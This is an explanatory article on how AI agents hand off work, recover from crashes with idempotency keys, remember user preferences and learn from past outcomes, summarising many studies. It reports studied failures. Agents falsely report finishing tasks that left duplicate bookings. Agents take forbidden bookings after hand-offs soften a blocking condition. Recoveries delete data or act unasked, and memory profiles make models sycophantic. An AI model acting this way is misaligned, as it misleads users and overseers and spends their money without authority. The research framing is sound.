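In these experiments, an agent wrote notes for itself, but many systems divide a task among several agents. Each agent starts with little in its context window besides a summary of the work so far. It has less to read, but it lacks whatever the summary left out. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) measures both effects in log-loss, the negative logarithm of the chance of success.

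Suppose an agent that inherits the full history completes the next part of a task 80% of the time, while an agent that inherits a summary completes it 75% of the time. The hand-off appears to cost five points. But the agent with the summary should have benefited from its shorter context. If a context of that length would normally allow 90% success, then

attention tax = ln(0.90 / 0.80) ≈ 0.12

hand-off tax = ln(0.90 / 0.75) ≈ 0.18

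A long history can make an agent perform worse (the "attention tax"), and so can information missing after a hand-off (the "hand-off tax"). A hand-off helps only if the missing information does less harm than the long history would, which isn't the case here.

Notes clearly help when the alternative is to leave the next agent with nothing but files. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, had a coding agent start 75 software-repair tasks and interrupted it at 181 points, such as just after its first edit. A new agent then took over the half-finished code. These are the results when both agents used the same Qwen model:

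| What the new agent received | Tasks solved | Median events | Prompt tokens over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 million |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 41 | 811,000 |
| Files and free-form notes | 51.4% | 53 | 602,000 |
| Files and notes with fixed fields | 50.8% | 55 | 660,000 |

Without a record, the new agent spent many events (single model actions or tool results) working out what the old one had changed and tested. The full log saved the most events, but it made the first prompt about 87,000 characters long, compared with about 10,000 for either free-form notes or notes with fixed fields. The two kinds of notes did about equally well, and their effect on the share of tasks solved was too small to be statistically significant for this model.

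The coding agents had a bug report that told them what to fix. A handover is harder when the first agent is still working out what the task requires. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules, such as a machine that stops for good unless the player sets its dials in time. Agents failed when they knew nothing about a world but nearly always succeeded when they received its rules in a note of at most 300 characters, so that is enough space for a good note.

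With each of six models, one agent played eight lives in a world and kept its whole history. For comparison, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each passed a 300-character note to the next. For four of the models, the chain ended up about where the single agent had been after four lives. The other two chains did worse.

Liu varied the chain to find out where the knowledge went. These are the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, out of 5, in the ten worlds where its chain lost most:

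| Arrangement | Average score in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| One agent with its whole history | 4.24 |
| A new agent each life, with the complete record | 4.29 |
| A new agent each life, with a note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| A new agent each life, with a note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

Changing the agent didn't lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the one before lowered it by another 1.82, about 70% of the total loss. According to Liu, this happens because a rule that takes several lives to work out exists at first only as scattered observations. The writer leaves them out because they don't yet mean anything, so the next agent can't compare them with its own. When a note stated a fact correctly, the next note repeated it 89% of the time, but a fact missing from one note appeared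 in the next only 14% of the time.

Better instructions didn't solve the problem. When Liu asked for a ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open, the score was 1.57. Longer notes of 1,500 characters raised it to 3.83 because they had room for raw observations. The worlds are artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that real work would suffer losses as large, but ordinary compaction also writes each summary partly from the last one. The remedy is to store the complete record outside the context window and write every new summary from it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already keeps the record this would need. Its session transcript retains the original messages after a summary, according to Anthropic's documentation.

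A hand-off can also pass on a fact without its implications. Suppose the employee's company requires a manager's approval for hotels above $200 a night, and the chosen hotel costs $207. One agent notices that the approval is missing, but writes in its summary for the booking agent that approval is "a formality and will follow". The booking agent then reserves the room without it.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*. In every case, a reviewing agent had correctly identified a condition that blocked an action. When the hand-off copied the condition directly, the next agent never took the forbidden action. When the hand-off deferred the matter to whoever was responsible for it, the condition was weakened in 76.7% of cases, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened the condition more often, in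 97.2% of cases, but the next agent took the forbidden action less often, in 31.9%.

The researchers designed these hand-offs to weaken the conditions and told the receiving agent that it didn't have to stop for a mere caveat, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They also repaired 64 damaged hand-offs by adding four fields: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out the stop label raised it to 7.0%, while leaving out any one of the other fields left it at zero. Telling the receiving agent to check its authorisation instead reduced the rate to 1.6%, but the hand-off itself stayed damaged for anyone who read it later. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) describes a similar loss with private information, where a summary keeps the fact but drops the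 restriction on sharing it.

### Restarting after a crash

An agent sometimes has to resume a task after a crash. For example, the trip agent has booked the train, and its harness sends a request to book the $620 hotel. The hotel accepts the booking, but the harness crashes before recording the receipt. When the harness restarts, it reads its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the task's state, which has no record of the hotel booking.

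LangChain's *Durable execution* explains how checkpoints work in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A developer divides the work into nodes, and the framework saves the state as they finish. After a crash, the run restarts from the beginning of the interrupted node, not from the line of code where it stopped. If that node books a taxi and then crashes while booking a hotel, it will book the taxi again when it restarts, unless the developer has wrapped each booking in a separate task whose result the framework saves.

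Developers can choose when LangGraph saves. It can finish saving before each new step begins, save while the next step is running, or save only when the run ends. The last option is the fastest, but if the run crashes midway, there is nothing to resume from. Even the safest option doesn't remove the gap in the hotel example, because the hotel and the harness keep separate records, so there is always a moment when the booking exists but the harness hasn't recorded it.

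A unique key, called an idempotency key, makes it safe to repeat the request. The harness creates and saves the key before it contacts the hotel.

| Event | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | $180 spent, hotel still to book | The same, plus the hotel request and its key |
| First request | The hotel charges $620 | The hotel charges $620 and stores the key with its reply |
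| Crash | The harness has no receipt | The harness has no receipt |
| Restart | The harness makes a new request | The harness repeats the saved request with the same key |
| Hotel's response | A second room for another $620 | The original confirmation |
| Total in the ledger | $800 | $800 |
| Money actually spent | $1,420 | $800 |

The protection depends on the harness sending the same key and the same request after the restart. AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, documentation for a similar framework, warns developers to generate the key inside a saved step, because otherwise the restarted program creates a new key and the service treats the request as new. The payment company Stripe returns its first response when a key is reused, but reports an error if the request's details have changed, according to its *Idempotent requests*. A model that chose again after the restart might pick a different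 room, so the harness should save the whole request.

Stripe may also delete keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeated request as new. If the harness crashes on Friday and restarts on Monday, the key may no longer prevent a retry from repeating the operation. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises developers to stop retrying after 24 hours and find out what happened to the original request.

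Some hotels don't accept idempotency keys. For these, AWS offers a setting that records the start of a step before running it. If the step is interrupted, AWS reports an error instead of running it again. With automatic retries switched off, this prevents a second booking, but the employee may end up with no room, so someone still has to ask the hotel whether the booking went through.

### Why checking first isn't always enough

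The agent could check its reservations before booking again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated episodes with nine models. The episodes involved lost or delayed replies rather than agent crashes, but both leave the agent unsure whether an action took effect.

When the service had carried out the request and only its reply was lost, the strongest models checked before retrying and duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes, because they checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

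Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee exactly one booking unless there is a known limit on how long a request may take. An agent sees the same empty list of reservations whether its hotel request was lost or will arrive in two hours. Any rule that eventually rebooks after a lost request will also book a second room when the original request is merely delayed, if the delay is long enough. When delays varied widely, even waiting an hour before checking finished the task without duplicates in only 84% of episodes.

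Offering keys on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, mainly because the models used the keys without being told to. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1" to it. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so its report is a poor way to detect duplicates.

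Other evidence suggests that the harness should supply the key. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examines recorded runs in which an agent's code failed partway through making several changes in simulated apps, mostly shopping apps. It estimates that 24.6% of the confirmed cases led to a harmful recovery. Of the 30 harmful recoveries in the sample, 20 repeated an action, 4 deleted something and 6 did something new that the user hadn't asked for. Most of the runs came from older or smaller models. In a pilot with 17 cases and one small model, keys made no clear difference because the model gave the same operation a new key.

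The harness could derive the key from the content of the request, so that identical requests always share one. But some repeats are intentional. If two colleagues need identical rooms, the hotel would treat the second booking as a copy of the first. In Trofimov and Novikov's sample, content-based keys would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, but they would also have matched necessary actions in 30 episodes. It seems safer to give each planned booking its own line in the ledger and tie the key to that line.

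### Restoring the agent doesn't undo the booking

Suppose the employee then decides to stay with a friend, and the harness restores the checkpoint from before the hotel booking. The agent's state now shows no hotel and $1,020 left, but the hotel still has the reservation and the card still shows the charge. Restoring a checkpoint changes only the agent's records, because the checkpoint contains only what the harness saved.

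The same limit applies on a single computer. Claude Code saves a checkpoint at every user prompt, and its rewind command can restore files that Claude changed with its file-editing tools. It does not restore files changed by shell commands and usually misses changes made by other sessions or most subagents, according to Anthropic's documentation.

To undo the hotel booking, the agent has to cancel it, which is a new action with its own request key and receipt. The agent also has to undo the right action. In three of the recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov examined, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the run began. If the hotel charges $80 to cancel, the employee has spent $260, a total that isn't in any earlier checkpoint.

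## How does an agent remember what a user prefers?

The employee's preference for trains over planes has to outlast the work trip. For the preference to affect a later booking, the employee has to reveal it, the software has to detect and record it, a memory store has to keep it, the harness has to retrieve it at the right moment, and the model has to apply it. If the agent books a flight anyway, any of these steps may have failed.

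### Noticing a preference and writing it down

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen et al., 2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state, from implicit ones, which the agent has to infer from behaviour. "I'd rather take the train" is explicit. Such statements are informative but rare. More often, a user picks the train on three trips out of four, or asks the agent to polish an email that complains about airport queues. These clues are ambiguous, since the train may have been cheaper.

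Software can write the preference down in three ways. With explicit saving, the employee tells the agent to remember it. The note is likely to be right, but the agent misses anything the employee doesn't think to mention. With automatic extraction, a model reads each exchange and picks out statements worth keeping. This catches more preferences, but the model also saves some one-off choices as habits. With background synthesis, a separate process reads many past conversations and rewrites the system's notes about the user. It can find a pattern across four trips that no single conversation shows, but it takes more compute, and the employee may not know what it concluded.

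Extraction soon produces statements that overlap with older ones. Mem0, an open-source memory system that Chhikara and colleagues described in 2025, leaves a model to sort them out. After extracting a candidate fact from the latest messages, Mem0 looks up the most similar memories in its store, and the model chooses one of four operations:

- **Add.** Nothing similar is in the store, so Mem0 saves "prefers trains over planes".
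- **Update.** The employee says that six hours on a train is too long, and the entry becomes "prefers trains for journeys under six hours".
- **Delete.** The employee says they now like flying, which contradicts the entry, so Mem0 removes it.
- **Ignore.** The employee repeats that they like trains, and the store stays as it is.

No fixed rule can decide whether "hates airports" repeats "prefers trains", so the design depends on the model's judgement. If the model deletes an entry wrongly, the entry that would have shown the mistake is gone. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism in *HabitusMem* that overwriting and deleting erase the difference between a preference that has changed and one that the user has withdrawn. For example, an employee who now prefers planes wants the agent to book planes, but one who told the agent to stop going on about trains may like them as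 much as ever.

### ChatGPT's memory since 2024

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT has moved in stages from explicit saving towards synthesis of memories in the background. Saved memories arrived in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote them only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest. Saved memories also went out of date.

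In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which read past chats and curated memories from them. It supplemented the saved memories but wasn't good enough to replace them. Dreaming V3, which began rolling out in June 2026, is meant to be the foundation of ChatGPT's memory for all users. It revises memories as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, ChatGPT now keeps a prose profile with sections such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of separate facts. Users can read a summary of the profile, correct an entry or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. Anthropic has a similar background process for agents, also called dreams.

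OpenAI tests whether the system carries context forward, follows preferences and stays current. In the first case, a user might ask what to buy for "my photography setup", and the model has to recall which camera they own. In the second, a vegetarian asks for meal ideas without mentioning meat, and the model has to suggest vegetarian meals. In the third, a user who is back from Singapore asks for a takeaway that is still open, and the model has to suggest places near their home.

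The Decoder reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% with the new system. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the one for staying current from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Even on its developer's own tests, the new system fails to follow a preference in more than a quarter of cases.

Dreaming reads old conversations, which takes compute beyond what the current answer needs. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so dreaming had been too expensive to offer to free users. OpenAI says it cut the compute needed to serve them by a factor of about five, which made it practical to offer them dreaming.

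Claude and Gemini also carry memories from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude as extracting memories at the end of a session, whereas ChatGPT could extract them after each turn. System prompts that users extracted in 2025 suggest that all three assistants usually put a fixed set of memories into the context at the start of a conversation, without searching for those relevant to the request.

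### Getting the preference back into the prompt

The simplest method is to load the user's whole profile into the model's context for every request. The context then always includes the user's preference for trains, so there is no risk of a search missing it. But it also includes the rest of the profile, even details that have little to do with the request.

Similarity search, which relies on a vector index, loads less. It compares the request's list of numbers, q, with each memory's list, m, by the cosine of the angle between them:

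similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| × |m|)

A score close to 1 means a close match. The harness gives the model the few memories with the highest scores, or all those above a threshold. The request "Book my trip to Lyon" should match the memory "prefers trains over planes" fairly well. It may not match "had ear surgery last month", although the surgery is a better reason not to fly.

A knowledge graph stores people, things and events as points, with labelled links between them. One link might connect the employee to the surgery, and another the surgery to the doctor's advice not to fly. The software can follow these links from the employee to the advice, even if the request and the advice have no words in common. This works only if the software created the right links when it read the original conversation.

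### Recalling a preference and acting on it

A preference that reaches the prompt can still have no effect. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) measures this by testing every preference twice. The "Know" test is a direct question about the preference, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The "Act" test is a task where the preference should matter but isn't mentioned, such as suggesting a place and a packing list for a spring picnic. A judge model compares the agent's answer to this task with one that the agent's model gave without any memory, and decides whether the memory made the agent take the allergy into account. The two tests ran in separate sessions so that one couldn't serve as a reminder for the other.

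The researchers tested 20 preferences for each of 50 synthetic users. They wrote each preference into the conversation history in three ways: the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing while asking for something else, or only behaved in a way that implied it. Each history was about 30,000 tokens long, most of it about other things. Without the history, the models answered fewer than 3% of the Know questions correctly, so guessing can't explain the results.

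| System | Recalled when stated | Recalled when mentioned in passing | Recalled when implied | Share of recalled preferences acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini with the full history | 83.7% | 9.1% | 11.3% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with similarity search | 97.6% | 20.0% | 39.7% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Mem0 | 97.7% | 30.9% | 52.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini with Zep, a knowledge graph | 52.9% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 16.7% |
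| Gemini 3.1 Flash with the full history | 99.5% | 56.1% | 80.9% | 57.0% |

The last column is an average over the three ways of expressing a preference. The best of the 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the full history, acted on about two-thirds of what it recalled. Preferences mentioned in passing were harder to recall than implied ones, probably because the implied ones came from conversations that kept returning to the topic. Another graph-based system, HippoRAG-v2, recalled 98% of the stated preferences, so Zep's low scores don't mean that knowledge graphs in general work poorly.

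The share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on was more than three times as high with Mem0 as with the complete conversation. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can use a short extracted statement more easily than the same fact within a long conversation.

They also traced the 722 cases in which the agent with Mem0 passed the Know test but failed the Act test. They put the original passage of conversation into the prompt, and the model then acted correctly in 30.7% of cases, so the search had failed to find the passage for that task. For the remaining cases, they stated the preference in a plain sentence. This fixed another 53.0% of the total, which means the model had been unable to work out the preference from the passage. In the last 16.2%, the model didn't act on the preference even when given the plain sentence. When users had stated the preference outright, failed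 retrieval was the largest cause, at 48.7%. So if the employee once said that they prefer trains and the agent books a flight, a failed search is the first thing to suspect.

Agents were least likely to act on preferences related to health, where a failure can do the most damage. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. But each preference in the experiment came from a single clear passage, and real histories are messier.

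### Preferences that change

The employee may go off trains after a bad winter of delays, or prefer them for work but not for family holidays. HabitusMem, the system that Lu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives each memory four fields to handle such cases. For this preference, a record could read:

prefers trains over planes | evidence: said so in message 14, chose the train three times | scope: work trips | status: active

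The agent uses the evidence to judge how far to trust the claim, and the scope to determine where the claim applies. The status changes to "superseded" if a newer preference replaces the claim, or to "retracted" if the user asks the assistant to stop using it.

A trained model with 9 billion parameters writes these records. It reads the raw history together with the current request and writes down only what is relevant to that request. For each new request, it writes a fresh set of records from the original log instead of editing its earlier notes, which avoids the cumulative losses in Liu's hand-off experiments. However, the model has to read a long history every time, and a history that exceeds its input limit has to be cut.

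Lu and colleagues tested HabitusMem on PersonaMem-v2, a set of 5,000 questions about synthetic users, some of whom change their minds or ask the assistant to forget something. The agent, a large Qwen model, answered 53.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly with HabitusMem, 47.0% with Mem0, 46.0% with a search over past passages, and 56.9% with the full history. When the agent had to write its own answers, a judge model scored them higher with HabitusMem (0.326) than with the full history (0.227).

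On VitaBench 2.0, agents use tools to order deliveries and book travel that suit a user's preferences. The Qwen agent succeeded in all four attempts at 13.1% of the tasks with HabitusMem, compared with 6.4% with Mem0 and 13.0% with the full history. It reached only 11.9% when given a list of the user's true preferences, so most failures on these tasks must have a cause other than not knowing what the user likes.

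The researchers' controls suggest that the four fields matter less than the choice of what to include. Without the current request, the writer's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 53.7% to about 40%. Training it to write plain sentences, with no evidence, scope or status, lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. On VitaBench, a larger share of tasks succeeded on all four attempts with the plain sentences (17.3%), though the average score was slightly lower.

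On questions that call for general knowledge, the Qwen agent got 64.4% right with no memory, but only 51.9% with the user's full history. With HabitusMem, which leaves out whatever isn't relevant to the question, it got 64.9%.

### When memory makes a model too agreeable

OpenAI's three tests reward a model for using up-to-date memories, but they wouldn't detect a model that uses a memory when it shouldn't. Suppose the employee asks whether the train or the plane is quicker to Lyon, door to door. Their preference should affect which ticket the agent books, but not its answer to this question. A model that slants its answer towards what the user would like to hear is being sycophantic, and several experiments show that memory makes models more sycophantic.

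In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), 38 students at American colleges took their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks, averaging about 90 questions each. The researchers condensed each student's chats into a memory profile, then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from Reddit posts. Other readers thought the people who wrote those posts had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong.

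Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave such answers 30% of the time. A memory profile raised that rate by 45 percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4's by 33 and GPT 4.1 Mini's by 16. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. The conversations themselves had much smaller effects, at 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction had more effect than the facts about the user.

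A larger Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter definition of failure, counting agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or qualification. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, with and without a one-paragraph profile of a synthetic user. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another user's profile made little difference. When 32,000 tokens of unrelated science, mathematics and coding separated the matching profile from the question, the increase shrank to 2.42 points.

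Extracting memories from conversations can also make a model more likely to adopt a user's mistakes. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who voiced a misconception in one conversation, and later asked the model a question that the misconception would lead it to get wrong. They measured how often the model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it could answer correctly without any context. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched in 5.7% of cases with the plain chat history, 41.2% with memories from Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the chat history to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much weaker on science and medicine, where GPT-5.2 never switched in more than 3.7% of cases.

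The chat history contains both the user's claim and the assistant's objections, but an extracted memory often keeps only the claim. When the simulated assistant criticised the misconception instead of supporting it, sycophancy with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. With Zep, which seems to retain more of what the assistant said, it fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user then admitted the mistake, the figure for Mem0 dropped to 6.9%. The models seem to treat a remembered opinion as evidence, whether or not it is true. When the stored belief was correct, it turned 72–87% of their wrong answers on moral questions into right ones.

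The same thing happens with facts. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put a natural-sounding but misleading memory before factual questions, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%.

### Personal facts where they don't belong

A memory can also be true but irrelevant to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. They gave 18 models questions, each with 4 to 16 memories, and the median failure rate for leakage was 53%. The worst combination was memories of a user's education in answers about health. In separate cases that tested for sycophancy, the median failure rate was about 98%. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with failure rates of 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy.

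The researchers ran an automated search for memories and questions that would trip models up, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of a model's three answers was bad, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in daily use. The differences between models are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro failed in only 4% of the cases where it should have used a helpful memory, but it failed every sycophancy case, so a model that is good at using memory can evidently still be bad at ignoring it when it should.

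*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds repetition to the list of faults. An agent that has learned about the employee's love of trains might work trains into its suggestions for films, birthday presents and weekend plans. Across six models and four kinds of memory, scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1% compared with the same model without memory. On questions that had nothing to do with the user, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 48.2 with Mem0. A model without memory has no facts about the user to bring up, so 99.9 isn't a realistic target for a model with memory. But the memory systems made the task harder than necessary by returning stored entries even when none was relevant, which the model then had to ignore.

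### Remedies and their price

Some of the harm can be prevented when the software writes the memory. Bensal and colleagues let the extraction step read the assistant's turns as well as the user's, and also tried replacing isolated snippets with a summary of the conversation. Both changes reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts. For the employee, the software might then store "thought trains were always faster; the assistant pointed out that the flight to Lyon is quicker" instead of "trains are always faster".

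Stricter retrieval reduces leakage and sycophancy but also makes helpful memories less useful. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the minimum similarity for retrieving a memory from 0 to 0.6, leakage fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. However, the models failed to make full use of a helpful memory in 97% of cases, up from 20%. Having another model select the memories cut leakage to 31% and raised failures on helpful memories from 19% to 27%, but hardly affected sycophancy. A user's belief about trains is relevant to a question about trains, so a relevance filter lets it through.

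The harness can also tell the model how to treat retrieved memories. The most balanced instructions in the same study came from an automatic method that revised them using examples of failures. They told the model to sort memories by how directly they related to the request, and never to treat a user's beliefs or preferences as facts. Hu and colleagues found that similar prompts and compression methods improved their scores by up to 20%, but the most helpful methods often made the agent worse at remembering, by up to 8.5% on a separate test.

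Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile, or summarising it differently, when a task calls for factual correction or disagreement. The harness would load "trains over planes" when the employee asks for a booking and leave it out when they ask which is quicker. Many requests combine a choice with a question of fact. If the employee asks "How should I get to Lyon?", the agent needs the preference to make a good recommendation, but it still has to report that the plane would save an hour.

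## Can an agent learn from how earlier tasks turned out?

An employee whose hotel claim was refused for lack of an invoice will probably ask for one next time. An agent can do the same with outcome memory, a record of what it tried and how that turned out. Most systems build and use this record in five steps:

1. **Record the attempt.** The harness keeps the agent's actions and their results, which together make up an episode. Here the agent booked a room, filed a claim with a card receipt, and received a refusal.
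2. **Judge the result.** A person, a program or a model decides whether the attempt succeeded. The refusal makes it a failure.
3. **Extract a lesson.** A model reads the episode and the verdict, and writes down what to repeat or avoid.
4. **Store the lesson.** The software adds it to the memory store and may merge it with older ones.
5. **Retrieve it.** When a similar task arrives, the harness puts the lesson into the prompt.

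The third step is delicate because a lesson can be too narrow or too broad. "That hotel gives no invoices" is too narrow, since it won't help at any other hotel, and it may be false if nobody asked for an invoice. "Never book hotels" is too broad, since it would prevent refused claims but leave the employee without a room. A better lesson is "Ask for an invoice before checkout, because finance refuses hotel claims without one", which includes the action, the situation and the reason. The agent can also use the reason to recognize when the lesson doesn't apply, for instance when the company pays the hotel directly.

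All three lessons fit the single refusal, but a second episode would help the agent choose between them. If finance had paid an earlier hotel claim that included an invoice, the agent could rule out "never book hotels".

### Episodes, lessons and reusable instructions

An agent can store the whole episode, a written lesson, or a skill, here meaning reusable instructions for a type of task, such as handling an expense claim from booking to refund. An episode is long, while a lesson leaves out whatever its writer didn't consider important.

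No form of memory is best for every task. *Memory Tax* (2026) compares different forms using a small Qwen model. On web tasks, lessons and workflows distilled from past episodes could beat the most similar episodes themselves, but on tool-calling tasks, several distilling methods did worse than plain episodes.

In software repair, how the record of an earlier task is laid out seems to affect whether it helps. In *REM*, Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) gave a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent 99 bugs to fix and a pool of 300 solved cases. Without memory, it fixed 23 in one run. With a summary or full transcript of an earlier case, it fixed 22 to 24, even when the researchers picked the related case. They then condensed each transcript of 55,000 to 170,000 tokens into about 270 tokens under four headings: where the fault was, what caused it, how to fix it and how to check the fix. The agent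 received the old code edits only if it failed a test, and the harness removed them after one reading. With this memory, the agent's success rate over three runs was 27.6%, compared with 24.9% without memory. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.22), but the cost also fell by 17%. The strongest models did worse with the same memory.

Good skills can help an agent a lot. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised success rates by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points. But when one session of the agent wrote the skills and a fresh session used them, success rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills.

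### Evidence that lessons help

Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningBank*, tested the five steps on WebArena's simulated websites. The agent started with an empty memory and worked through the tasks one after another, without access to correct answers. After each task, a model judged the attempt, and the software extracted several lessons, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice itself. It added them to the store without merging. These are the shares of tasks completed:

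| Model | No memory | Whole episodes | Workflows from successes | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

Part of the gain came from lessons drawn from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures as well. But adding failures to the workflow method lowered its score from 44.4% to 42.2%, so a system needs a way to identify what to avoid from a failed attempt.

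*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how to avoid losing lessons when an agent's notes are updated. An earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had a model rewrite all its notes after each task. In one run, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model scored without notes.

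ACE stores lessons as separate numbered entries, each with counts of how often it helped or harmed. One model call attempts the task, another reviews the attempt, and a third proposes new entries. An ordinary program then merges these into the list. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps such as email, ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score from 42.4% to 59.4% when the reviewer could see correct answers. Without those answers, the score still reached 57.2%, because the reviewer could learn from whether the code ran or crashed.

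*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both systems on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and found different results for each. ACE raised success on household tasks from 78.4% to 97.8%, and progress on simulated science experiments from 66.9% to 91.9%. ReasoningBank raised success on the household tasks to 85.1% but didn't improve progress on the experiments, and on a third test it scored 68.3%, compared with 69.0% without memory. Zeng and colleagues were comparing both systems with one of their own, and they had to adapt some methods to the tests.

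The largest gain so far comes from robotics. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra steer a simulated two-armed robot directly from camera images. For each task, the model practised on up to 15 training scenes. After each scene, it read its commands and the official result, then rewrote a file of lessons limited to 32 kilobytes. The researchers then froze the file and tested the model on 510 other scenes. Success rose from 46.7% without the file to 81.7% with it, and from 11.3% to 82.5% on tasks that need high precision. Both versions had an outline of each task taken from a demonstration, so the difference comes from the lessons. Weaker models also improved when they read GPT-6 Astra's file.

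### What Anthropic's 39% compared

*Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, a 2025 announcement from Anthropic, introduced context editing, which clears old tool results, and a memory tool that lets Claude keep files from one conversation to the next. On Anthropic's internal set of complex search tasks, using both improved performance by 39% over a baseline with neither, and context editing alone improved it by 29%.

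Most of the gain therefore came from removing text. If both percentages are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool to context editing improved performance by about 8% (1.39 / 1.29 ≈ 1.08). Anthropic doesn't report the baseline score or the number of tasks, and it doesn't separate notes used within one task from lessons carried over to another, so the figure is weak evidence that an agent learns from earlier outcomes.

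### How a wrong verdict becomes a wrong lesson

In the hotel example, finance eventually gave a clear verdict. But when an agent files a claim with only a card receipt, it first sees the message "claim received". A judge that reads no further will call this a success, and the agent will store the lesson "a card receipt is enough for hotel claims". When the refusal arrives two weeks later, the harness has to connect it with the original attempt, or the agent will keep the wrong lesson in memory and repeat the mistake.

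Model judges make many such errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that their judge was right 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts really succeed and the judge is equally accurate on successes and failures. It would correctly mark about 29 attempts as successes (0.727 × 40) and wrongly mark about 16 failures as successes (0.273 × 60). More than a third of the 45 attempts that the agent learns from as successes would then be failures.

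This did little harm in their test. They simulated judges of different quality by flipping some of the correct verdicts. Task success was about the same for judges between 70% and 90% accurate, though it was highest with perfect verdicts. This may be because much of the advice, such as checking an account name twice, is sound whether or not the attempt succeeded. The card-receipt lesson, however, depends entirely on the verdict.

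Bad feedback did more harm in finance. Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested ACE on sorting items in financial documents into 139 categories, with the notes updated during the test. Accuracy was 70.7% without memory. It rose to 76.7% when ACE had correct answers to learn from, but fell to 67.3% when it didn't. On a test of financial calculations, ACE helped even without the answers.

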